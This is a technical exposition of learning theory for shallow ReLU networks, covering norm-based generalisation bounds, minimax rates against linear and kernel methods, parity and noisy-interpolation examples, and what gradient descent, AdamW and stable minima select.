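With $B = 10$, $C = 2$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the first term is 0.4. We can use the loss that is 1 for wrong answers and falls linearly to 0 as $y f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1. If a network satisfies $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ on every training example, its probability of an error on new data is then at most about 0.41, with 95% confidence. This is a weak guarantee, since random guessing on balanced classes gives 0.5, and including the missing factor of 2 leaves no guarantee. Reducing the first term to 0.04 would take a million examples.

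The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter. It contains neither the width nor the dimension, so networks with ten neurons and a million neurons get the same guarantee if both have path norm 10. It also gives a scale for judging norms. Fitting random labels exactly requires a complexity of at least 2 and hence, using the safe constant, an average norm of at least $\sqrt N/(2C)$, which is 25 in the example. If a network fits its labels with a much smaller norm, the labels have structure that random labels lack.

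However, the bound does not determine how large the norm will be. One has to choose $B$ before seeing the data, or add a small term to the bound for choosing it afterwards, and the norm needed to fit the labels may grow with $N$. The bound is also a worst case over the whole ball, so a large bound does not imply that a particular minimiser predicts badly.

Kernel methods satisfy a bound of the same form. By the reproducing property, the supremum over functions of RKHS norm at most $B$ equals $B\,\|\sum_i \xi_i k(\cdot, x_i)\|$, whose expectation is at most $B\sqrt N$ times the largest value of $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. Networks and kernels therefore differ in which functions have a small norm. For example, a single neuron with unit weights has path norm 1 but usually lies outside Bach's RKHS.

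For deep networks, Nakhleh and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity of their norm balls $\mathcal{B}_L$ at every depth, and in many cases the bounds grow only mildly with depth. With one input variable, their saturation theorem $\mathcal{B}_L \subset 2\mathcal{B}_2$ implies that the complexity is at most twice that of the shallow ball $\mathcal{B}_2$. These bounds are less reassuring for deep networks trained with weight decay, which controls the norm defining $\mathcal{B}_L$ only weakly.

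### Rates for noisy regression

Suppose the labels are $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $f$ is an unknown function of norm at most $B$ and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\hat f$ minimise the squared training error among functions of norm at most $B$. Replacing this bound with the penalty $\lambda\|f\|$, for a suitable $\lambda$, gives an equivalent problem.

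A short argument shows that $\hat f$ approaches $f$. Since $f$ itself was a candidate, $\hat f$ has at most the same training error. Expanding the squares gives

$$\frac1N\sum_i \left(\hat f(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2 \le \frac2N\sum_i \varepsilon_i \left(\hat f(x_i) - f(x_i)\right).$$

The difference $\hat f - f$ has norm at most $2B$, so the right-hand side measures how closely such a function can fit the noise. The Rademacher calculation applies with $\varepsilon_i$ in place of $\xi_i$. Without a free affine term, the expected squared error is at most $8BC\sigma/\sqrt N$, which does not depend on $d$.

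Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, find the exact exponent. They take inputs in the unit ball and measure $f$ by its Radon seminorm, so affine functions are free. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on $d$, the expected squared error of $\hat f$ is at most

$$B^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)^{\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}.$$

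This holds at the training inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and $N$ is large enough, the same rate in $N$ also holds for new inputs.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. The best network with $K$ neurons approximates a function of norm $B$ with error of order $B K^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$, and estimating the parameters of $K$ neurons adds a squared error of order $\sigma^2 K/N$. The total squared error is smallest when $B^2K^{-(d+3)/d}$ and $\sigma^2 K/N$ are about equal. Solving for $K$ and substituting it back gives the rate above.

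This rate is minimax up to logarithmic factors, because Parhi and Nowak prove that every estimator has an error of at least order $N^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ for some function in the ball. They also prove that linear methods, whose predictions are linear functions of the labels, cannot achieve a better rate than the slower $N^{-3/(d+3)}$. Kernel regression with squared error is a linear method.

| Inputs $d$ | Exponent, regularised network | Exponent, linear methods at best | Extra data for a tenfold lower error: network | Same, linear methods |
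|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 18 times | 22 times |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 42 times | 460 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 59 times | 22,000 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 94 times | $2 \times 10^{34}$ times |

The last two columns ignore logarithmic factors. As $d$ grows, the network's exponent tends to $\tfrac12$ and the exponent for linear methods tends to 0. This slow convergence of linear methods in high dimensions is called the curse of dimensionality.

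### Does the dimension return through the constants?

The constant in Parhi and Nowak's bound depends on $d$ in a way they do not work out. This matters because the sharp exponent exceeds $\tfrac12$ by only $3/(4d+6)$. With 10 inputs and a million examples, the larger exponent reduces the error by a factor of about 2.5, which a constant that grows with $d$ could easily cancel. The exponent $\tfrac12$ is safer because the short argument above gives it with explicit constants.

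Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) address this problem in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. They bound the metric entropy of the norm ball, which is the logarithm of the number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover it, and which determines the rate. Their bound is $\epsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$ times a constant that grows at most linearly in $d$. The resulting rate is $N^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$, slightly slower than the minimax rate but faster than $N^{-1/2}$. It also holds for noise with heavier tails than Gaussian noise. However, their path norm measures a neuron's input weights by the sum of their absolute values, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length, so part of the dependence on $d$ may have moved into the norm.

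The norm can also hide a more basic dependence on the dimension, because all these rates assume that the function's norm stays bounded as $d$ grows. Many simple functions, such as the bump $(1 - \|x\|^2)^2$ discussed earlier, do not have this property. Norm-based guarantees therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality only for a particular set of functions, which contains single neurons but excludes some quite smooth functions.

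### Which functions a fixed kernel misses

A linear method must approximate every possible target using the same $N$ functions, which are fixed before the labels are used. The norm ball contains waves in every direction, and in high dimensions there are far more nearly perpendicular waves than examples. Training can fit a network's directions to the labels, so the network needs neurons only for the directions that matter.

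Parhi and Nowak describe the space as one of mixed variation. It contains functions with $d + 1$ square-integrable derivatives, which are very smooth in all directions. It also contains ridge functions $g(w^\top x)$ whose profile $g$ has only two derivatives. These ridge functions are rough along only one direction, and they produce the gap between networks and linear methods.

With one input there is only one direction, and the smaller gap there comes from functions that are rougher in some places than in others. Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with a function that oscillates quickly in one region and slowly in another. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, oversmooths the fast part when $\lambda$ is large and fits the noise in the slow part when $\lambda$ is small. A ReLU network with weight decay fits both parts. In two dimensions, a network and a thin-plate spline (the corresponding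 kernel method) both recover a sum of three Gaussian bumps, but only the network does well on a triangular wave in a random direction. These comparisons are visual, and Parhi and Nowak tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each method.

Networks do not have this advantage for every target or over every classical method. If a function has $d+1$ square-integrable derivatives, the minimax rate is $N^{-(2d+2)/(3d+2)}$, and kernel methods designed for such functions achieve it. At $d = 10$ this exponent is 0.69, while the exponent guaranteed for networks is 0.57. With one input, some older nonlinear methods, such as wavelet shrinkage and locally adaptive splines, achieve the same $N^{-4/5}$ rate as networks.

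### Adapting to a few relevant directions

In many problems, the label depends on a few linear combinations of the inputs, so that $f(x) = \phi(Ux)$, where $U$ has $k$ orthonormal rows and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Bach showed that the variation norm of such an $f$ is no larger than that of the $k$-dimensional function $\phi$. A neuron $\rho(a^\top Ux - b)$ is also a neuron in $x$ with input weights $U^\top a$, which have the same length as $a$. Any network that computes $\phi$ therefore gives a network that computes $f$ with the same path norm, and the bounds in terms of $B$ apply with the norm of $\phi$.

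Follain and Bach (2024) state in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* that kernel ridge regression does not benefit from such structure unless the target already belongs to the kernel's Hilbert space. Their method learns the kernel by averaging a simple one-dimensional kernel over projections $w^\top x$, which it chooses using the labels, so the lower bound for linear methods doesn't apply to it. They prove that its expected loss converges to the minimum at the rate $\min\left((d/N)^{1/2}, N^{-1/6}\right)$, up to logarithms. With 10,000 examples, the first term is smaller up to about 460 dimensions, and beyond that the second term gives a rate that doesn't depend on $d$. In their experiments, the method predicts better than kernel ridge regression and compares favourably with a shallow ReLU network. So the crucial difference seems to be whether a method can choose directions after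 seeing the labels, which some kernel methods can do.

### Parity data and the cheapest fit

Minimising the norm does not always find the relevant directions, as Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023) show in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*. Their inputs are the $2^d$ corners of a cube, with every coordinate equal to $\pm1$. The label, called the parity, is the product of all the coordinates, so it is $1$ when the number of negative coordinates is even and $-1$ when it is odd.

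A ridge function can fit these data exactly. The sum of the coordinates takes the values $-d, -d+2, \dots, d$, and the parity alternates from each value to the next, so a zigzag function of the sum fits every label. Along the unit vector $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$, neighbouring values are $2/\sqrt d$ apart and their labels differ by 2. The slopes are therefore $\pm\sqrt d$, and the Radon seminorm is $2(d-1)\sqrt d$. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that any ridge function within $\tfrac12$ of every label has a seminorm of at least $d^{3/2}/(2\sqrt2)$, so no other ridge function that fits the data has a much smaller seminorm.

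A function that varies in many directions can fit the same data at a much lower cost. Let $d$ be even. For each corner $w$ of the cube, take a tent-shaped function of $w^\top x$ that is nonzero at $w^\top x = 0$ and falls to zero at $w^\top x = \pm2$. The corners with $w^\top x = 0$ differ from $w$ in exactly half of their coordinates, so they all have the same parity, and one tent of height $\pm1$ fits them all. At every other corner the tent is zero. Each tent has seminorm $2\sqrt d$, and each corner lies under the peak of a fraction $q \approx \sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ of the tents. Averaging all the tents and dividing by $q$ gives the correct label everywhere, with a seminorm of at most

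$$\frac{2\sqrt d}{q} \approx 2.5\,d.$$

For 100 inputs, this seminorm is about 250, compared with 1,980 for the zigzag. A fit's seminorm cannot be of lower order than $d$, because any single neuron with unit weights has a correlation of at most order $1/d$ with the parity, so the output weights must add up to at least order $d$. The fit with the smallest seminorm therefore uses many directions, even though the data depend on only one.

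This is consistent with Bach's inequality, which only bounds the norm of $f$ above by that of its one-dimensional profile; here the norm of $f$ is much lower. A low norm still gives a guarantee, but one should not expect to identify the relevant direction from the minimiser itself.

### Too few examples for parity

The same construction shows that minimising the norm can require more data than necessary. Suppose a learner is given $N$ random corners with their parities and chooses an interpolant of least norm. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that if $N$ is much smaller than $d^2/\sqrt{\log d}$, then with probability at least $\tfrac12$ every such interpolant predicts almost no better than zero does.

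The proof compares two norms. To predict new parities with root-mean-square error at most $1 - \alpha$, a function needs a seminorm of at least $\alpha d/8$. But memorising the training examples is cheaper. In high dimensions random corners are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a neuron can respond to a small group of training points and remain inactive on the rest. With neurons of this kind, some interpolant has a seminorm of at most $4N\sqrt{\ln d}/d$. The minimiser's seminorm is no larger, so

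$$\alpha \le \frac{32\,N\sqrt{\ln d}}{d^2}.$$

For $d = 1000$ and $N = 1010$, this inequality gives $\alpha \le 0.085$. Yet 1,010 examples are enough to identify the parity of an unknown subset of 1,000 coordinates with probability above 99.9%. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which coordinates belong to the subset, and solving the equations recovers the subset. In general, order $d$ examples suffice by this method, so minimum-norm interpolation needs at least about $d$ times as many, up to a logarithmic factor.

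Ardeshir and colleagues also prove that order $d^3$ examples are enough for the minimum-norm interpolant, if one clips its values to $[-1, 1]$. This number follows from the Rademacher bound. The norm is of order $d$ and the inputs have length $\sqrt d$, so the bound is of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, which becomes small once $N$ is well above $d^3$. Ardeshir and colleagues believe the gap between $d^2$ and $d^3$ could be narrowed.

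Regularising instead of interpolating does not help here. For any $\lambda$, the norm of the regularised solution is at most that of the minimum-norm interpolant, since otherwise the interpolant would have no higher training loss and a lower penalty. The inequality for $\alpha$ therefore also applies to the regularised solution.

A better defence of the norm is that the competing method, solving equations modulo 2, assumes that the target is a parity function and fails when even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Kernels are a fairer comparison. There are $2^d$ parity functions, one for each subset of the coordinates, and they are orthogonal under the uniform distribution on the cube. With $N$ examples, a kernel method combines $N$ fixed functions, which can capture on average at most a fraction $N/2^d$ of the squared length of a parity function. With 30 coordinates and a million examples,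 the mean squared error averaged over all parity functions is therefore at least 0.999, where predicting zero gives 1. Nearly all parity functions involve at least a quarter of the coordinates, and for these, order $d^3$ examples are enough for the minimum-norm interpolant. Minimising the norm thus takes more examples than solving the equations, but exponentially fewer than any fixed kernel.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

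Noise causes a different problem, even with one input. Hanin showed that every minimum-norm interpolant is accurate if the labels come from a function of bounded slope without noise. But if the labels are pure noise at $N$ evenly spaced points in $[0,1]$, the slopes between neighbouring points are of order $N$, and the total change of slope is of order $N^2$. With $B$ this large, the Rademacher bound grows with $N$, so it gives no useful guarantee.

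Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analyse the interpolants directly. The inputs are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the true function $f^*$ has bounded slope, and the penalty includes the biases but not the skip connection, so the minimiser is unique. The error on new data is the average of $|f(x) - y|^p$. For $1 \le p < 2$, overfitting is "tempered": with high probability, the error stays within a constant factor of the noise level, and the factor grows like $1/(2-p)$. For $p \ge 2$, which includes the usual squared error, they prove that overfitting is "catastrophic" when $f^* = 0$ and the noise is Gaussian, meaning that the error grows without limit as $N$ increases.

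The large errors come from spikes between training points. For example, four neighbouring points might have labels $0, 1, 1, 0$ and gaps of $0.0001$, $0.001$ and $0.0001$, with slope changes at the two outer points opposite in sign to those at the inner points. The minimiser then extends the steep lines through the first pair and the last pair until they meet in the middle gap. The lines have slopes $\pm10{,}000$, so they meet at a height of 6, although all four labels are 0 or 1.

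In general, the height of a spike is proportional to $\ell_2/\max(\ell_1, \ell_3)$, where the $\ell_i$ are the three gaps, so a tall spike requires both outer gaps to be short. The probability that both are shorter than a small fraction $m$ of the typical gap is about $m^2$. The average contribution of the spikes therefore behaves like

$$\int_0^1 m^{-p}\cdot 2m\,dm,$$

which equals $2/(2-p)$ for $p < 2$ and is infinite for $p \ge 2$. At $p = 2$ the integral only just diverges, which suggests that the squared error grows no faster than the logarithm of $N$. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for such slow growth, although the error does move away from the best achievable value.

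If the inputs lie on an even grid, two short gaps never occur. Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is then tempered for every $p \ge 1$. In the example with four points, equal gaps of $0.001$ would lower the spike from 6 to 1.5. With random inputs, whether overfitting is tempered depends on how the result is stated, even for $p < 2$. The expected error over random training sets is infinite, because the first two points are occasionally so close together that the line through them is extremely steep at the edge of the interval.

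These spikes are also evidence that having few neurons does not guarantee good predictions. They appear because the penalty on the biases merges two neighbouring kinks into one. The connect-the-dots function keeps both kinks and stays between neighbouring labels, so its overfitting is tempered for every $p$. If the biases are unpenalised, the connect-the-dots function and the function with spikes both have the minimum norm, but the squared error stays bounded for the first and grows without limit for the second.

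If the biases are unpenalised and the noise is continuously distributed, adding a second output would almost surely remove the spikes, by Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak's theorem on networks with several outputs.

The spikes matter much less for classification, since only the sign of the output affects the predicted class. Joshi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, who found tempered overfitting in that setting.

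The most direct remedy is to balance training error against the norm instead of interpolating. Joshi and colleagues point out that the prediction error then converges to the best achievable value. Parhi and Nowak's theorem shows that, with one input, the squared distance to the true function falls like $N^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. Interpolation and regularised fitting use essentially the same penalty, so the failure comes from requiring an exact fit to noisy labels.

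This remedy requires a suitable $\lambda$, which depends on the noise and on the unknown norm of the target. It also requires a global minimum of the regularised loss, and Liu and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard in general. Gradient descent without a penalty may stop at a flat minimum instead, and such minima have different rates.

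## What gradient descent reaches in theory

The guarantees in the previous section apply to global minimisers of a regularised loss. In practice, one trains a network by gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeatedly updates them by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss is not convex in $\theta$, so gradient descent need not reach a global minimum.

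### Training as a convex problem

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) avoid the nonconvexity for shallow ReLU networks by rewriting training with weight decay as a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. Their networks have no biases, but appending a constant 1 to every input adds them, and weight decay then penalises the biases too.

The reformulation handles each activation pattern separately. An activation pattern is a possible set of training inputs on which a neuron is active. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. For pattern $i$, let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active input and a 0 for each inactive one. The weight vectors $u$ with this pattern form a cone $K_i$, where the neuron's outputs $D_iXu$ are linear in $u$.

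As in the earlier argument for powers below one, neurons with the same pattern and output weights of the same sign can merge without raising the penalty, here because the cone $K_i$ is convex and the norm obeys the triangle inequality. Each pattern therefore needs at most one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the input weights of these two neurons multiplied by the size of their output weights, the training problem becomes

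$$\min_{p_i,\,q_i \in K_i} \; \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i D_iX(p_i - q_i) - y\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i\left(\|p_i\| + \|q_i\|\right).$$

This objective is convex, and linear inequalities define the cones, so standard solvers find the global minimum. Each nonzero $p_i$ in the solution then gives a neuron with input weights $p_i/\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$ and output weight $\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$. Each nonzero $q_i$ gives a neuron in the same way, but with a negative output weight. The original problem has the same minimum value whenever the network has at least as many neurons as this solution has nonzero $p_i$ and $q_i$.

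The difficulty is the number of patterns, which is at most $2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$ if $X$ has rank $r$. For 100 points in the plane, with biases, there are at most 9,902 patterns and about 59,000 unknowns. In 10 dimensions the bound is the 35 trillion mentioned earlier. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by a multiple of $d^3r^3(N/r)^{3r}$, which is polynomial in $N$ for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank. They also propose solving the problem with a random sample of patterns. This takes much less computation, but the result is optimal only among networks that use the sampled patterns.

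### Finding the best next neuron

The greedy methods mentioned earlier do not list all the patterns, but to add a neuron they must match the current errors $e_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ by solving

$$\max_{\|w\|^2 + b^2 = 1}\; \Big|\sum_{i=1}^N e_i\,\rho(w^\top x_i - b)\Big|.$$

Bach notes that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU neurons, even to solve within a constant factor of the optimum. He also tries replacing it with convex problems that can be solved in polynomial time, but the resulting guarantee needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$. He leaves open whether any polynomial-time method can avoid this exponential growth.

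The difficulty again comes from the number of activation patterns, and it also makes the result of training hard to check. If gradient descent has stopped, the network is a global minimum of the regularised problem exactly when no unit neuron matches the errors by more than $\lambda$. Checking this condition means solving the same maximisation problem.

Pilanci and Ergen argue that the exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable because training even a two-neuron network is NP-hard. But that result fixes the width at two, whereas their convex problem requires a sufficiently wide network. Bach's observation is more relevant to wide networks. Both are worst-case results, so gradient descent may still succeed on typical data.

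### Infinitely many neurons

An infinitely wide network can start with neurons in every direction, which removes the need to search for the next one. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach use this idea in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018). They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size tends to zero. They prove that if the loss is convex in the network's predictions, the initial neurons are diverse enough, and the flow converges, then its limit is a global minimiser.

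The reason is that neurons grow multiplicatively. Write a neuron's parameters $(w, b, v)$ as $r\theta$, where $\theta$ has length 1. Scaling all the parameters by $r$ multiplies the neuron's output by $r^2$. If $M(\theta)$ is the match between the unit neuron $\theta$ and the current errors, the chain rule gives, for squared error without weight decay,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 4\,M(\theta)\,r^2.$$

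Weight decay subtracts a constant multiple of $r^2$ from the right-hand side. If the flow settled at a network that was not optimal, some direction would still match the errors too well. Any neurons near that direction would keep growing exponentially, so the flow could not have settled. This argument fails if there are no neurons near that direction, which is why the initial neurons must be diverse. For example, if all the neurons start out identical, they stay identical. The full proof also has to deal with neurons that change direction as they grow.

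The theorem does not bound how wide the network must be or how long training takes. Because finding the next neuron is hard, we should expect at least one of these to be very large in the worst case.

### The norm that gradient flow selects for classification

With the logistic loss and no penalty, the weights of a network that classifies every training example correctly grow without bound, because the loss never reaches its infimum. The function divided by its norm can still converge. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* reviews the linear case, where the weight vector converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of $y_if(x_i)$ over the training set when the weight vector has length 1.

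Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a counterpart for infinitely wide shallow networks. They assume that the initial neurons cover every direction, that the normalised distribution of neurons converges, and that the relative influence of the training examples on the gradient converges. The limit then solves

$$\max_{\|f\| \le 1}\; \min_i\; y_i f(x_i),$$

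where $\|f\|$ is the variation norm, with biases penalised. Up to scaling, this is the same as minimising the norm subject to $y_if(x_i) \ge 1$ for every $i$. The representer theorem covers this problem, so some solution has at most $N$ neurons. Gradient flow therefore selects the norm that weight decay would impose, even though the loss contains no penalty.

If only the output weights change during training, the same loss leads to the largest margin in Bach's RKHS instead. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1, and two neurons with fixed directions whose outputs on it are 2 and 1. If only the output weights change, their growth rates stay in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the smallest sum of squared weights for a given margin. If both layers change, the neurons grow multiplicatively and the first neuron's share of the total weight tends to 1, which gives the smallest sum of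 absolute weights.

Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes convergence, which they leave unproven, and requires a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ReLU, they have a partial result for continuous input distributions, under a condition they call arguably too strong. For networks of finite width, they cite a result by Lyu and Li that guarantees only a critical point of a nonconvex margin problem.

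The function that gradient descent reaches also depends on the initialisation. If the initial weights are large and the step size is small, the network first behaves like a kernel method and approaches the maximum-margin classifier for that kernel. It moves towards the variation-norm solution only later, so stopping early can give a different kind of function.

### Weight decay outside the loss

The theory adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, whereas many training programs shrink the weights in a separate operation, multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. For plain gradient descent the two are identical, because

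$$\theta - \eta(\nabla\mathcal L + \lambda\theta) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal L.$$

They differ for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate $s_j$ of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, and the points where training can rest are still the stationary points of the penalised loss. The variant AdamW leaves the shrinkage out of this division, which is called decoupled weight decay. It rests where

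$$\frac{\partial_j\mathcal L}{s_j} + \lambda\theta_j = 0.$$

If the $s_j$ are constant, these are the stationary points of $\mathcal L + \tfrac\lambda2\sum_j s_j\theta_j^2$. The penalty is still a sum of squares, but each parameter has its own coefficient, which depends on its gradients during training.

The difference is greatest in the idealised case where $s_j$ equals the current size of the gradient, so that only the gradient's sign matters. When the parameters stop changing, each one has either zero gradient and size at most $1/\lambda$, or size exactly $1/\lambda$ and a gradient that pushes it outwards. These are the conditions for a stationary point of $\mathcal L$ subject to $\max_j|\theta_j| \le 1/\lambda$.

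A limit on the largest weight does not limit the path norm. For example, the neuron $2\rho(x)$ with balanced weights has $v = w = \sqrt2$. Splitting it into 100 equal neurons with $v = w \approx 0.14$ lowers the largest weight tenfold but leaves the sum of squares at 4. In this way, a wide enough network can compute any finite shallow network's function with arbitrarily small weights, so the limit has no effect at large width. In this idealised case, the representer theorem doesn't describe what AdamW reaches. With noisy gradients from small batches, the weighted sum of squares is probably a better description.

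### Minima that gradient descent can stay near

A different approach is to ignore how gradient descent reaches a minimum and ask whether it could stay there. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. Its curvature in each direction comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. For $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is $-0.5$ when $h = 15$, and the distance shrinks. When $h = 25$ the factor is $-1.5$, and gradient descent moves away in larger and larger jumps. To stay near the minimum, it needs

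$$\lambda_{\max}(\nabla^2\mathcal L) \le \frac2\eta.$$

A minimum that satisfies this condition is called stable. With a larger step size, a minimum must be flatter to be stable. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it hovers around $2/\eta$, a regime known as the edge of stability. This suggests the condition is relevant to real training, although it comes from a quadratic approximation.

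Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, translate flatness into a property of the function. They consider one input variable, squared error $\mathcal L = \frac1{2N}\sum_i(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$ and an exact fit, and prove that every stable minimum satisfies

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \le \frac1\eta - \frac12,$$

where the weight function $g$ depends only on the training inputs. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the result to several inputs, and a short proof covers both cases.

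**Proof.** For neuron $k$, let $P_k$ be the fraction of training inputs that activate it, $\bar x_k$ the mean of these inputs, and $m_k$ their mean distance from the neuron's fold. We average the gradient of $f_\theta(x_i)$ with respect to the parameters over all $i$. In this average, the component for $v_k$ has size $P_k\|w_k\|m_k$, the component for $(w_k, b_k)$ has length $P_k|v_k|\sqrt{1 + \|\bar x_k\|^2}$, and the component for the output bias is 1.

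At an exact fit, the Hessian is the average of the matrices $\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^\top$. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient, since the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. Applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to each neuron gives

$$\lambda_{\max} \ge 1 + 2\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,\tilde g_k, \qquad \tilde g_k = P_k^2\, m_k\sqrt{1 + \|\bar x_k\|^2}.$$

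Combining this with $\lambda_{\max} \le 2/\eta$ gives $\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,\tilde g_k \le 1/\eta - 1/2$. ∎

Flatness therefore bounds a path norm in which neuron $k$ has weight $\tilde g_k$. The function alone does not determine which way a neuron faces, so $g$ takes the smaller of the values for the two directions. In several dimensions, the result is a weighted Radon seminorm, which is the total variation of $g(w,b)$ times the measure that the Radon formula recovers from $f$. If $g$ were 1 everywhere, this would be the ordinary Radon seminorm.

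The weighting changes which functions are preferable. In the four-point example from the one-dimensional theory, with the inputs shifted to $-1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5$, the single neuron, the parabola and the two-neuron network all have Radon seminorm 2. The weighted seminorm is 0.71 for the single neuron, 0.53 for the parabola, and close to 0.35 for a network with two kinks just inside the middle gap. With $\eta = 1$ the limit is 0.5, so gradient descent cannot stay at the single neuron, which is the sparsest solution, but the theorem does not exclude the network with two kinks.

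The loss is not differentiable when a kink falls exactly on a training input. For this case, Mulayoff and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term, which is small when the weights are bounded and the network has only a few more neurons than the function has kinks.

Nacson and colleagues also show that stability limits what shallow networks can approximate. The pyramid, whose Radon seminorm is infinite, also has an infinite weighted seminorm if it lies well inside the region covered by the data. Shallow networks that are stable at a fixed step size therefore cannot approximate it arbitrarily well, but the network with two hidden layers that computes it can be a stable minimum. They also prove that sufficiently smooth functions in odd dimensions have shallow approximations that can be stable at some fixed step size.

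### Noisy labels with one input

An exact fit is a poor assumption when the labels are noisy. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, drop it. The Hessian then has a second term that involves the training errors, and the limit on the weighted seminorm becomes

$$\frac1\eta - \frac12 + x_{\max}\sqrt{2\mathcal L(\theta)},$$

where $x_{\max} \ge 1$ is a bound on the size of the inputs. This holds at any sufficiently flat point where the loss is twice differentiable, whether or not it is a minimum.

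They also show that stable minima cannot fit pure noise exactly. For $N$ evenly spaced inputs, the weighted seminorm of any interpolant is of order $N^2$ with high probability, so an interpolating minimum is stable only if the step size is at most of order $1/N^2$. The spiky interpolants in the previous section are therefore unstable at any fixed step size once $N$ is large enough.

Under further assumptions, Qiao and colleagues prove that the squared error of a stable solution falls as $N^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for the regularised minimiser. The step size plays the role of $\lambda$. A larger step size excludes more of the irregular functions, but one that is too large also excludes the true function. The assumptions include bounded weights and a training error no larger than that of the true function, and the theory does not guarantee that gradient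 descent reaches a training error this low.

The rate holds only in the interior of the data, such as the middle two thirds of the interval when the inputs are uniformly distributed. Near the ends, $g$ is close to zero, so flatness hardly restricts the function.

### Neurons that are rarely active

Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so the edge matters. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study inputs uniformly distributed in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$. They find that a neuron whose fold lies at distance $t$ from the centre has weight of order $(1 - t)^{d+2}$.

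The fold cuts off a cap of height $h = 1 - t$, which contains a fraction of the data of order $h^{(d+1)/2}$. The weight includes as factors the square of this fraction and the mean distance from the fold, which is of order $h$, so the weight is of order $h^{d+2}$. In 10 dimensions, it is of order $10^{-12}$ at $h = 0.1$. A neuron that is active on very few examples barely affects the average gradient, so it can have large weights without making the minimum sharp.

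**Theorem.** Let $d \ge 2$, and let the labels have Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Every estimator has an expected squared error of at least order $N^{-2/(d+1)}$ for some bounded function with weighted seminorm at most 1.

The idea of the proof is to hide information in the caps. About $h^{-(d-1)/2}$ disjoint caps of height $h$ fit around the ball. Give each cap a neuron that is zero outside it and reaches height 1 at its top. Each of these neurons has path norm $1/h$. The total path norm is of order $h^{-(d+1)/2}$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, but the total weighted norm is of order

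$$h^{-(d-1)/2}\cdot\frac1h\cdot h^{d+2} = h^{(d+3)/2},$$

which tends to zero. The weighted seminorm therefore allows any subset of these neurons to be present.

Choose $h = N^{-2/(d+1)}$, so that each cap contains about one training example. A single noisy label is not enough to tell whether a cap's neuron is present, so any estimator gets a constant fraction of the caps wrong. Together the caps fill a fraction of order $h$ of the ball, which gives the error in the theorem. The ordinary path norm of these functions is of order $N$, so weight decay would penalise them heavily.

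In 10 dimensions, the lower bound is $N^{-0.18}$. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about 316,000 times as much data, compared with 59 times for the regularised minimiser. The upper bound that Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove decays even more slowly, with an exponent of $0.05$. It assumes that the network fits every label at least as well as the true function does. A smooth fit will usually violate this assumption wherever the noise is small, so the assumption is strong, although they call it mild.

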